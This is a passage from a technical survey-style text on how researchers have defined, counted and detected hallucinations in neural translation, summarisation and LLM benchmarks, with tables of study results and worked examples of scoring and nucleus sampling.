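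### Hallucinations without tampering

Raunak and colleagues call a hallucination "natural" if nobody has altered the source. They divide these into detached hallucinations and oscillatory ones, which repeat words or phrases, and trace both to mismatched sentence pairs in the training data. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) search for natural hallucinations that occur when a system translates clean text of the kind it was trained on.

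They trained a German–English system on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and used it to translate the rest, of which about 1.3 million pairs were clean enough to use. Because a random sample would have contained very few hallucinations, they applied several automatic detectors and, for each one, took the 250 translations with the worst scores and more from the worst 0.4%. Of the resulting 3,415 translations, professional translators judged 2,048 correct, found lesser errors in 1,073 and identified 294 as hallucinations.

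| Type | What the German source says | The system's translation | Number found | Agreement between translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | When the rules make a compromise impossible, this is called aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia , which is the name of aporia." | 86 | 0.86 |
| Strongly detached | In Stockholm above all, bus and underground fares cost too much | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." | 90 | 0.45 |
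| Fully detached | Go up to the rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." | 118 | 0.89 |

The 294 hallucinations are about 9% of the labelled translations, but the researchers chose translations that looked suspicious, so 9% isn't the system's hallucination rate. The 294 are about 0.02% of all 1.3 million translations, which is a minimum because the detectors may have missed others.

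Only 44 of the 118 fully detached translations were distinct, and the system also produced the sentence about friendly staff for a source about mobile phones. Four of the 44 were exact copies of sentences in the training data, and the others contained long stretches of text that were common there.

### Wrong names and missing content

Guerreiro and colleagues count a translation as a hallucination only if it is detached from the source. They exclude mistranslated names and dates, because a system that turns "Müller" into "Miller" is evidently working from the source, though badly. They also exclude omissions, because if a system translates half a sentence correctly and leaves out the rest, what it wrote still comes from the source. Agarwal and colleagues had included some of these omissions, because output that stops early has few words in common with a full translation.

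Guerreiro and colleagues support the boundary with results from their detectors. Several detectors usually flagged the same hallucination, while most other errors set off only one. COMET-QE, a program that estimates translation quality without seeing a human version, did well on the lesser errors but badly on hallucinations. This is decent but indirect evidence that the two groups differ in more than severity. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the translation system had stopped drawing on the source.

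Whether an error counts as a hallucination also doesn't depend on how much harm it can do. A wrong drug name in a translated prescription is more dangerous than an unrelated sentence about hotel staff, which the patient would immediately recognise as a mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that wrong names are critical errors for systems in real use.

### How the detectors fared

| Detector | What it checks | Result |
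|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | The average log-probability of the words in the translation | Best of the methods that need no human translation |
| COMET | Quality, judged with the help of a human translation | About as good |
| COMET-QE | Quality, judged without a human translation | Missed nearly all fully detached hallucinations |
| Repeated phrases | Whether a phrase recurs more often than any phrase in the source | Found 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations, with no false alarms |
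| Repeated output | Whether different sources get the same translation | Flagged 47 translations, of which 10 were hallucinations |
| Attention to the end marker | Whether the system attends mostly to the token that ends the source | Flagged almost only correct translations |

The model confidence score is

(1/*L*) × Σ log P(word *k* | earlier words, source)

where *L* is the length of the translation. This is the average training penalty described earlier, with the sign reversed. If every word had a probability of 0.8, the score would be −0.22, and if every word had a probability of 0.2, it would be −1.61. Low scores were the best warning of a hallucination. So these translations were confident only in their phrasing. The probabilities behind them were low, and a developer could have used them to warn the reader.

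An earlier rule counted a translation as a hallucination if its character overlap with the human version was below 1%. Researchers had used it on unfamiliar kinds of text, where systems hallucinate much more. It was nearly useless on clean text, flagging just two of the 1.3 million translations.

Most of the errors were also easy to repair. The researchers took 200 translations with low confidence scores, produced ten alternatives for each by randomly disabling parts of the network, and kept the alternative that COMET-QE rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by two-thirds. They concluded that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" rather than a deep defect, although the fully detached ones were hardest to fix.

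### A translation half related to its source

The Stockholm sentence is a good test of when a translation counts as detached from its source. The translation omits the tickets, the buses and the complaint about prices, but keeps the city and perhaps a trace of public transport. The hotel is an extrinsic addition because the source doesn't mention one.

Agarwal and colleagues describe hallucinations as "completely untethered", so this translation shouldn't count as one, since the word "Stockholm" still ties it to the source. If it had appeared after someone inserted a token, it would probably have counted under their test anyway, because it has no two adjacent words in common with the human version and the standard formula therefore gives an adjusted BLEU of zero. Raunak and colleagues' description, "completely inadequate", could be read as either including or excluding it. Guerreiro and colleagues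 created the "strongly detached" category because they found many cases like this one.

The new category is useful but vague. Two translators each labelled 400 translations, and the last column of the table above shows how well they agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed closely on fully detached translations (0.89) but only moderately on strongly detached ones (0.45), even after three hours of tutorials. A stricter reader who rejected the whole category would get a total of 204 instead of 294 for the same system.

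### Translation by large language models

Many researchers now translate with large language models, which can follow instructions and comment on their own work. These models make different errors from earlier translation systems, and the definitions of hallucination published in 2025 and 2026 have diverged.

Some researchers still define hallucination by its detachment from the source. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes it as fluent output "partially or entirely unrelated to the source", which would include the Stockholm sentence. Others borrow the term "intrinsic hallucination" from summarisation. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) applies it to translation, and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) explains that an intrinsic hallucination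 contradicts a reference, such as the text to be translated. Read literally, this definition leaves out the errors that made the word "hallucination" popular in translation research. For example, "The staff were very friendly and helpful" is unrelated to a sentence about mobile phones but doesn't contradict it.

*Fact over Fiction* (2026), on Sinhala-to-English translation, cites Raunak and colleagues and later work by Guerreiro's group for its categories. It classes swapped names and altered numbers as "strongly detached", although Guerreiro and colleagues had excluded wrong names in 2022. It labels each word separately, so a rate based on its labels would be a share of words rather than sentences.

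*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) has the broadest definition of hallucination, which covers any failure to follow the instruction to translate, including output in the wrong language and refusals. A refusal is unfaithful as a translation, but "hallucination" is an odd term for it because the original worry was that readers wouldn't notice the error, and a refusal is easy to notice.

Counting methods also vary. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses BLASER 2.0-QE, a program that rates how close a translation is in meaning to its source, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). The researchers convert this rating into a hallucination score and count every translation above a chosen threshold as a hallucination. This method can process large amounts of text, but a different threshold would give a different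 rate for the same translations.

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe what they found at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. They prefer the broader word "overgeneration" and distinguish four grades:

- **Oscillatory:** the output repeats words to an extreme, such as the Italian "aspetta" ("wait") over and over.
- **Detached:** all or nearly all of the content is absent from the source. They include refusals, such as an apology for not translating a line with swearing in it.
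- **Partially detached:** a fluent translation comes with additional material, such as "Certainly!" and an introduction.
- **Minimally detached:** the translation is largely correct but contains a few plausible words that are not in the source.

The last grade is the hardest to detect. In one example, the English source mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation attributes the programme to North Korea. The writer may have meant North Korea, and a human translator might add the name to help the reader, but the addition could also be wrong or politically sensitive. Guerreiro and colleagues would be unlikely to have called this translation detached.

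Vasileva and Sim found 54 overgenerations, mostly refusals and comments, in a public test set of 4,901 segments (about 1%). They searched only the translations with very low quality scores, so they probably missed small insertions like "North Korea". In a set of 197 English–Italian segments with translators' comments, they found 22 (about 11%). Both collections were built to test detectors, so neither percentage is a rate for language models in general.

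One of their detectors closely resembles Deng and Byrne's 2005 model. It matches the words of the translation with those of the source and flags any run of two or three words that have no match. It misses single-word additions, but flagging every unmatched word would raise too many false alarms, because good translations also contain words with no counterpart in the source, such as the "a" in "I am a teacher".

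## Summaries: unsupported by the source or untrue

Summarisation researchers would call the "North Korea" in that Dutch translation a hallucination. They use the word for any text that the source doesn't support, even a single word in an otherwise accurate sentence.

### Small additions to accurate text

This narrower kind of error was already familiar in data-to-text generation, where a program writes prose from a table or database. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017), Wiseman, Shieber and Rush trained models to write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. They used "hallucinates" for statements that the statistics did not support, a year before Agarwal and colleagues' paper on translation.

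Reiter (2018), in *Hallucination in neural NLG*, describes hallucinated content as things that are "not true, or at least are not in the input data". This combines two different tests, whether the content is true and whether it is in the input. In one example, the input described Cotto as a coffee shop near The Bakers. One system called it a pub, which contradicts the input. Another said it had low prices, which could have been true but wasn't in the input. Reiter considered both errors unacceptable.

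Models learned to add unsupported details partly from their training examples. The *WikiBio* dataset pairs tables of biographical facts with written descriptions, and *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) found that 62% of the descriptions contained information missing from the table. But poor examples can't be the whole explanation. *ToTTo* (2020) introduced a dataset whose descriptions match their tables, and a model trained on it still added unsupported words such as "first" and "winning".

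Summarisation researchers had described the same fault under other names. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) calls the faulty outputs "fake summaries". Later researchers usually cite a 2020 study for "hallucination" in this sense.

### How Maynez and colleagues counted hallucinations

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains at least one span of one or more words that the article does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article don't count as hallucinations.

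"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source article, from extrinsic ones, which add material that isn't there. In one example, the article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and mentions Sadiq Khan as a likely rival. A system that called Khan a former mayor produced an intrinsic hallucination, because Khan and the office both appear in the article. A system that called Goldsmith "Nigel" produced an extrinsic one. Another system gave the year of the election as 2016, which was also extrinsic, but true.

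The articles came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC stories, each paired with a one-sentence summary by its journalist. The researchers took 500 articles at random from the test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by these systems:

- **PtGen** can copy words directly from the article.
- **TConvS2S** uses a different kind of network and takes account of the article's topics.
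- **TranS2S** is a Transformer trained only on this task.
- **BertS2S** has the same design as TranS2S but starts from BERT, a model pretrained on a large body of other text.

Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries, marked the unsupported spans and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. In a second round, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether each hallucinated summary from the four systems was true. A summary counted as factual only if all three agreed that it was true.

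| Summaries by | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic, but summary factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% | 3.4% |
| BertS2S | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Journalists | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% | Not tested |

All the percentages are shares of 500 summaries, and some summaries contain both types.

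The last row shows that, by this definition, BBC journalists hallucinated about as often as the programs. The journalists' sentences introduce the articles instead of condensing them, so they often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The journalist's sentence about Goldsmith, for example, also gave the year 2016. A model trained to imitate these sentences learns to add such facts whether or not it has accurate information. But the programs produced intrinsic hallucinations at least twice as often as the journalists did.

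Across the four systems, the annotators judged only about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations to be factual. For BertS2S, the figure was about 10%. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That goes a little beyond their data, because the annotators judged whole summaries, not individual additions. A summary that correctly adds "2016" but gets the candidate's name wrong is untrue, and a summary counted as factual only if every annotator agreed. The share of individual additions that were true was therefore probably higher.

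Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the annotators. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, and its correlation with faithfulness was 0.2 at most. A program that estimates whether one text follows from another did better, with a correlation of 0.43.

### "Intrinsic" changes its meaning

Most researchers now use the later definitions of Ji and colleagues, under which an intrinsic hallucination has to contradict the source. Some cases are therefore classified differently than they were by Maynez and colleagues. For example, the article about Goldsmith doesn't state whether Khan had ever been mayor, so "former mayor", which Maynez and colleagues count as intrinsic, is extrinsic under the later definitions. An intrinsic hallucination in the older sense can also be true. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a journalist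 who writes "President Obama" about an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them.

The newer version is easier to make exact. van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, analyses it in terms of logical consequence, where *S* ⊨ *c* means that the claim *c* follows from the source *S*. A claim in a summary then falls into one of three groups:

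- *S* ⊨ *c*: the claim is faithful.
- *S* ⊨ not-*c*: the claim is an intrinsic hallucination.
- Neither *c* nor not-*c* follows from *S*: the claim is an extrinsic hallucination.

van Deemter also asks whether the source follows from the output, which catches omissions when a program is supposed to express everything in its input. A summary would nearly always fail that test, since its purpose is to leave things out.

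None of the three groups depends on whether *c* is true, but deciding what follows from a source does take some knowledge of the world. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, raises the problem of statements that are likely but not certain, and a reader's comment below the post gives a medical example. A summary can safely call a patient insulin-dependent if the patient's notes mention type 1 diabetes, but not if they mention type 2. An annotator who knew nothing about diabetes couldn't tell these cases apart.

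### Is a true addition an error?

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) argue that some hallucinations improve a summary. They used BART, a newer pretrained model, to summarise 800 XSum articles, then checked every entity in the summaries, such as a person, place, date or number.

| Entity in the summary | Number | Share |
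|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Extrinsic and true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Extrinsic and false, or impossible to confirm online | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic | 55 | 1.9% |

So 441 of the 862 extrinsic entities, or 51%, were true. That is much higher than the 6% above, although the articles came from the same collection. BART may have stored more facts than the earlier systems, but Cao and colleagues also used a different unit, judging each name or date separately, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from better models.

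One true addition was "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", where the article had only "Mr Juncker". Another was that Marl Park, where a chameleon was found, is in Cardiff. Cao and colleagues think such details help readers, and journalists evidently agree, since they often add them. Maynez and colleagues also find hallucinations acceptable "if they lead to better summaries that are factual".

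The main counterargument is that the reader cannot verify the addition from the source. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers treat extrinsic hallucinations with caution for this reason, even though some are true and helpful. BART also wrongly added that a siege in Sydney took place at the "Waverley cafe". Someone who has only the article and the summary cannot tell that "Cardiff" is right and "Waverley" is wrong. With 441 true additions and 421 false or unconfirmed ones, that reader could do little better than guess. True additions can also go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, so a model that had learned to attach the title to his name would make an error when summarizing a later article.

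Readers may assume that everything in a summary comes from the article, and so attribute any addition to its author. A true statement can also be misleading. In an example Reiter takes from earlier work, a report says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would call any statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue. By that test, Juncker's title is acceptable but the sentence about Thomas is a hallucination, which seems right. The test is hard to apply at scale because someone has to know what readers will infer.

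The case for caution is stronger, at least for BART, because its additions were so often wrong. Better models' additions will be right more often, but readers still won't be able to check them against the article. A system could largely answer that objection by marking the details it adds.

Cao and colleagues also tried to separate true additions from false ones automatically. They compared two probabilities for each entity:

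*p*(entity | rest of the summary) and *p*(entity | rest of the summary, article)

The second probability averaged 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. As in the translation experiments, the worst output tended to have low probabilities, which a reader wouldn't see. A classifier that used both probabilities and whether the entity appeared in the article judged factuality correctly 91% of the time, compared with 81% for treating every entity missing from the article as false.

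The researchers then used the classifier to penalise false entities while training a summariser. As measured by the same classifier, the share of factual entities in its summaries rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share of true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. Someone who counts every addition as an error would consider the second increase a decline in quality.

### Four summaries of one source

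Suppose the source is this true sentence: "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911."

| Summary | Compared with the source | Compared with the world | If the world counts as the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Curie won two Nobel Prizes." | Faithful | Factual | Faithful |
| "Curie won the chemistry prize before the physics prize." | Unfaithful (intrinsic) | Not factual | Unfaithful (intrinsic) |
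| "Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes." | Unfaithful (extrinsic) | Factual | Faithful |
| "Curie, who was born in Paris, won two Nobel Prizes." | Unfaithful (extrinsic) | Not factual | Unfaithful (intrinsic) |

The middle two columns differ only for Warsaw, the addition that Cao and colleagues would welcome. They would also differ for a summary that corrected a mistake in its source, such as the wrong year for the *Titanic*.

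The disagreement disappears in the last column, where "source" includes world knowledge. A faithful claim is then a true claim, so faithfulness and factuality mean the same thing. Extrinsic hallucination almost disappears too, because world knowledge supports or contradicts nearly every definite claim. If the source is a single sentence about Curie that doesn't give her birthplace, "Born in Paris" is an unsupported addition. If the source includes world knowledge, it is a contradiction.

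### How "source" came to include the world

Researchers broadened the term because a chatbot answering a trivia question has no source document. Ji and colleagues wanted one survey to cover question answering as well as tasks like summarisation, so they let the source vary by task. The source is a text in summarisation, a table in data-to-text generation, and the earlier conversation or supplied background text in dialogue. For question answering, they say researchers look mainly for intrinsic hallucinations "where the source is the world knowledge".

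Liu and colleagues see this as part of a general drift in which many later researchers still referred to "sources" but counted knowledge bases or general knowledge among them. Van Deemter is more explicit about the change. When someone asks a model an open question or requests an essay, it is hard to say what input the output should express. An evaluator then has to ask whether the output is true rather than whether it follows from an input. Using "hallucination" for both kinds of failure makes the change easy to miss.

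*HalluLens* (2025) measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data and treats hallucination and factuality as separate. In practice, its extrinsic tasks rely on Wikipedia, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026).

When a model reproduces a private email address from its training data, Ji and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the address isn't in the source that the user supplied, even though the training data supports it.

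Treating everything a model has read as its source also creates a logical problem. Van Deemter notes that such a source would tend to contradict itself, and in classical logic every claim follows from a contradiction. Taken literally, the definition would therefore make every output faithful. An evaluator can avoid this by using a different logic or, more simply, by choosing a limited and fairly consistent collection, such as Wikipedia, as the source.

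### What recent benchmarks count

Many current evaluations test whether a response is "grounded", meaning that a supplied document supports it. Those from 2025 and 2026 mostly distinguish faithfulness from factuality in what they test, but often not in the terms they use.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, gives a model a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Automated judges first reject any response that doesn't fulfil the request, then accept the rest only if the document fully supports them, so adding a true fact from outside the document counts against the model. The paper calls the result a "factuality score", although it measures faithfulness to the document. *AraHalluEval* (2025), an evaluation of Arabic models, checks answers against the world and summaries against their source, but it too uses "factuality" for the summaries. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate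 LLM Performance?* (2026) uses two older collections of news summaries labelled for "factual consistency", which means consistency with the article.

The names matter more when someone combines the scores. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, put the grounding test alongside tests of factual recall, web search and questions about images, and average the four. Two of the models they tested show what the average hides:

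| Model | Grounding in a document | Factual recall | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 50.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 52.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a much better choice than o3 for summarising contracts, but o3 is slightly ahead on average. Cheng and colleagues do publish the separate scores and advise readers to look at them.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is unusual in giving true additions their own label. An addition is "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. Clear hallucinations that fail this test are "unwanted", and doubtful cases are "questionable". The paper also uses "extrinsic" in yet another sense, only for additions that are not factual. Curie's birth in Warsaw would be benign, and only the claim about Paris would be extrinsic.

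The label changes which models look good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, fewer than the 54% of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When questionable and benign cases also counted, Claude's rate rose to 84% and Llama's to 80%, so their order reversed. (These rates are far higher than in ordinary use, since the researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.)

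However, annotators find the middle categories hard to apply. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.75 for summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly unwanted, but 0.58 when they also had to label the benign and questionable ones. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) nevertheless uses the *FaithBench* annotations to test automated judges.

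Other recent work judges how well the source supports a text, not whether the text is true. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), on medical summaries, labels each piece of text supported, partially supported or unsupported, and counts partial support as unfaithful. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) counts even opinions, such as "friendly" or "cozy", as hallucinations if the source doesn't contain them. In a pilot study of advertisements, however, van Deemter encouraged annotators to overlook phrases like "family-friendly atmosphere", because they would be hard to prove false in court. The same advertisement could therefore contain a hallucination under *SHAM-Bench*'s instructions but not under van Deemter's.

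*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) argues for replacing the yes-or-no label with a description of how the source supports each claim. A reader could then see whether a claim repeats the source, follows from it or goes beyond it. The description for "born in Warsaw" would show that the source doesn't contain the claim, but the reader would still have to check whether it is true.

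## How repetitive and incoherent text came to be called hallucination

Most of the faults described so far show up only when someone compares an output with its source or with the facts, but anyone can see that a summary repeating "April April April" to the end of the page has gone wrong. Researchers call this kind of fault *degeneration*. Some also count it as hallucination, although it is nearly the opposite of the fluent, plausible falsehood that most people mean by the word.

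### Degeneration

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, define degeneration as text that is "bland, incoherent, or gets stuck in repetitive loops". In one test, they gave GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year, the opening of a mock news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. When the software searched for the most probable continuation, GPT-2 repeated the name "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" again and again. When the software picked words at random according to their probabilities, the text was incoherent, with "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge."

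The definition of degeneration refers to neither a source nor the facts. There are no unicorns in the Andes, so it would be pointless to ask whether either continuation is true. Text can therefore be degenerate whether or not it is faithful or factual. If a model writes "The *Titanic* sank in 1912" forty times in a row, the text is degenerate even though the sentence is true, while "The *Titanic* sank in 1913" is false but not degenerate.

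### Why the most probable text repeats itself

Software that always takes the most probable next word, or uses beam search to look for a highly probable sequence, relies on the assumption that a good model gives its highest probabilities to the best text. Holtzman and colleagues found that this assumption fails for longer passages.

Models get stuck repeating a phrase because of a feedback loop. Each time the phrase appears, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again. Once the phrase is more probable than any alternative, software that always picks the most probable word will repeat it, which raises its probability further, and nothing in the procedure breaks the loop. The researchers saw this effect with the vast majority of phrases they tried, short or long, and even with random ones.

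People, by contrast, regularly choose words to which a model assigns fairly low probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is a basic property of language, because people avoid stating the obvious. They also doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem.

To measure repetition, they had GPT-2 continue 5,000 web documents from openings of up to 40 tokens. Each continuation could run to 200 tokens, and it counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

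| How the software chose each word | Typical probability of a token | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| (Text by people) | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Always the most probable | 0.67 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 0.68 | 28.94% |
| At random from all words | 0.04 | 0.22% |
| At random from the 40 most probable | 0.15 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.36% |

The middle column is a geometric mean, equal to 1 divided by the paper's perplexity score. By this measure, the looping text is unnatural because its words are about eight times as probable as the words people use. The last column makes beam search look better than it should, because wider searches loop less mainly by producing shorter texts.

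Picking at random from all words prevents loops but often produces nonsense. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unsuitable words, each with a tiny probability, but together they come up fairly often. Once one is picked, the model has to continue a sentence that already makes little sense. In a story about stranded whales, this method produced a "umidauda migration", apparently of some kind of bird.

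Nucleus sampling, the remedy that Holtzman and colleagues proposed, removes the unlikely words and picks at random from the rest. With *p* = 0.9 and the textbook example used earlier, "So long and thanks for", it works as follows:

1. The software ranks the candidates: "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08).
2. It keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. The top two reach only 0.77 and the top three reach 0.92, so "that" drops out.
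3. It divides the remaining probabilities by 0.92 so that they add up to 1 again, which gives 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.
4. It picks one of the three words at random.

The number of candidate words that remain changes from word to word. If one candidate has a probability of 0.95, only that one remains, but if hundreds of words would fit, hundreds can remain. A fixed limit of 40 would include unsuitable words in the first case and exclude good ones in the second.

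Nucleus sampling reduced repetition to nearly the level of human writing, but it did nothing to make the text true. In the whale story, it produced readable sentences that began with whales and moved on to birds.

Later researchers have looked for causes beyond how a model chooses its words. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between loops in a model's output and repetition in its training data, and they greatly reduced degeneration by making models pay less attention to repeated words during training. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that read text from images of documents, still uses the older term "degeneration" for endless repetition and argues that the method of choosing words isn't solely to blame.

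### Loops become a type of hallucination in translation

Holtzman and colleagues thought repetition was less of a problem in translation because the source text leaves the system less freedom. But translation systems still get stuck repeating words or phrases, and translation researchers classified this as hallucination. Raunak and colleagues included it in their 2021 definition of a natural hallucination.

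One definition of hallucination in machine translation includes any severely inadequate translation of an unaltered source, "fluent or otherwise", so it covers repetitive and incoherent text. A *detached* hallucination must be fluent, but an *oscillatory* one need only be inadequate and contain repeated sequences of words. In one example, a German sentence about a factory reaching an output of 30 million pizzas was translated as "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades, but has been", and the output continued similarly.

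That sentence is repetitive, but it also doesn't mention pizzas, so it would count as unrelated to its source even without the repetition. A translation that gets the meaning right and then repeats it is harder to classify. The definition excludes it if "inadequate" refers only to meaning, but includes it if "inadequate" describes any translation that a translator's client would reject.

Raunak and colleagues then tried to produce each type on purpose. They suspected that the pattern of mismatched sentence pairs in the training data determines the type. They trained one German–English model on 160,000 ordinary pairs and four others on the same pairs plus about 21,000 bad ones. The bad pairs followed a different pattern for each model:

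- **Different sources, different translations:** 21,000 German sentences, each with its own unrelated English sentence.
- **Different sources, shared translations:** 21,000 German sentences that share just 21 unrelated English ones.
- **Repeated sources, different translations:** 21 German sentences, each appearing 1,000 times with a new unrelated translation every time.
- **Repeated pairs:** 21 mismatched pairs, each appearing 1,000 times.

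The researchers had every model translate the same 21 German sentences and read the results.

| Bad pairs in the training data | All hallucinations | Oscillatory | Exact copies of a training translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Different sources, different translations | 7 of 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Different sources, shared translations | 9 of 21 | 1 | 8 |
| Repeated sources, different translations | Not reported | 16 | 0 |

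The model with repeated pairs memorised them and gave the wrong translation word for word. Shared translations mostly led to fluent sentences copied from the training data, such as one about a football player who had never experienced such a victory. Repeated sources led to loops. The results were similar but weaker in the other direction, from English to German, where repeated sources produced loops in 10 of 21 translations and no other pattern produced any.

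The loops probably occur because a model trained on a thousand conflicting translations of one sentence has no single translation to learn, so it falls back on common phrases. Raunak and colleagues suggest that this kind of data makes the part of the model that writes the translation unstable, but they did not test the mechanism. The experiment used only 21 sentences, and its errors were far more concentrated than in a normal collection. Even so, the difference between 16 loops and one is hard to dismiss. It also suggests that the two types of hallucination have different causes, which makes the paper's use of one term for both awkward.

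The bad data hardly affected BLEU, the usual quality score, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed the problem. On ordinary test sentences, the German–English model trained without the bad data scored 33.65, and the four trained with it scored between 33.26 and 34.03.

### The 2022 survey

Ji and colleagues begin their survey by naming two problems, degeneration and hallucination. They describe degeneration in almost exactly the words of Holtzman and colleagues, whom they cite. They then write that researchers "concurrently" discovered that models produce text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, and that this became known as hallucination.

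The word "nonsensical" blurs the distinction, because incoherent text is degenerate by the first description and nonsensical by the second. Either name could therefore apply to the "Bolivian Cavalleros". Text that repeats in a loop might also count as nonsensical.

Citations show that the survey by Ji and colleagues drew on work by Raunak and colleagues that counted loops as hallucinations, but it is only a guess that this work is why the survey's definition includes the word "nonsensical". Ji and colleagues cite Raunak and colleagues, among others, when they state that models produce nonsensical or unfaithful text. For the definition itself they cite four other works, including the summarisation study by Maynez and colleagues. Raunak and colleagues don't cite Holtzman and colleagues, although *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* sounds like an echo of the earlier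 paper's title.

The survey's definition also covers the leaked email address mentioned earlier, which is similar to a repetitive loop only in that neither appears in the source.

One of the survey's authors later used the word more narrowly. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, list phonetic errors, hallucinations and oscillations as separate kinds of mistake. They took their method of adding noise to the training data from Raunak and colleagues, but did not follow them in counting oscillation as hallucination.

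### The argument for a common cause

Ji and colleagues put different kinds of failure under one definition without arguing that they belong together. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) connect repetition, degenerate text and hallucination, proposing that all three are "fallback behaviors" of a model that lacks the knowledge to continue correctly.

To create that situation, they wrote 95 questions with short lists of answers and asked for more answers than exist. One prompt begins "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", but the rings have only five. After the fifth, a model can stop, change the subject, repeat itself or make something up. The researchers labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or repeated, and counted only the first appearance of a wrong answer as a hallucination. They also used 100 questions from an existing collection, versions of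 those questions about made-up people, and requests for biographies of more and less famous people.

They tested several families of open models. The most useful was Pythia, whose eight sizes all had the same training data. The results were consistent:

- **Size:** Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, repeated themselves less and hallucinated more. On questions about invented people, hallucinations made up about 15% of answers from models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones.
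- **Training:** Early in training, a model mostly repeated itself. Later versions gave more correct answers and more false ones.
- **Instruction tuning:** Models with further training on following instructions generally repeated less and hallucinated more, although the largest Llama 3 model often stopped early instead.
- **Random choice of words:** More randomness reduced repetition but increased hallucination, and it also cost some correct answers. Nucleus sampling had the same effect.

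Nucleus sampling, the 2019 remedy, reduces loops, but the last result shows that it also replaces some of the repetition with new falsehoods when a model can't supply any more facts.

Single answers showed a similar order. A model usually gave correct items first, then false ones, and then repeated itself. In biographies the change was gradual. Ivgi and colleagues measured it by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by the total number. If each word is one token, "a rose is a rose is a rose" scores 3/8, or 0.375. Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8, while biographies by weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

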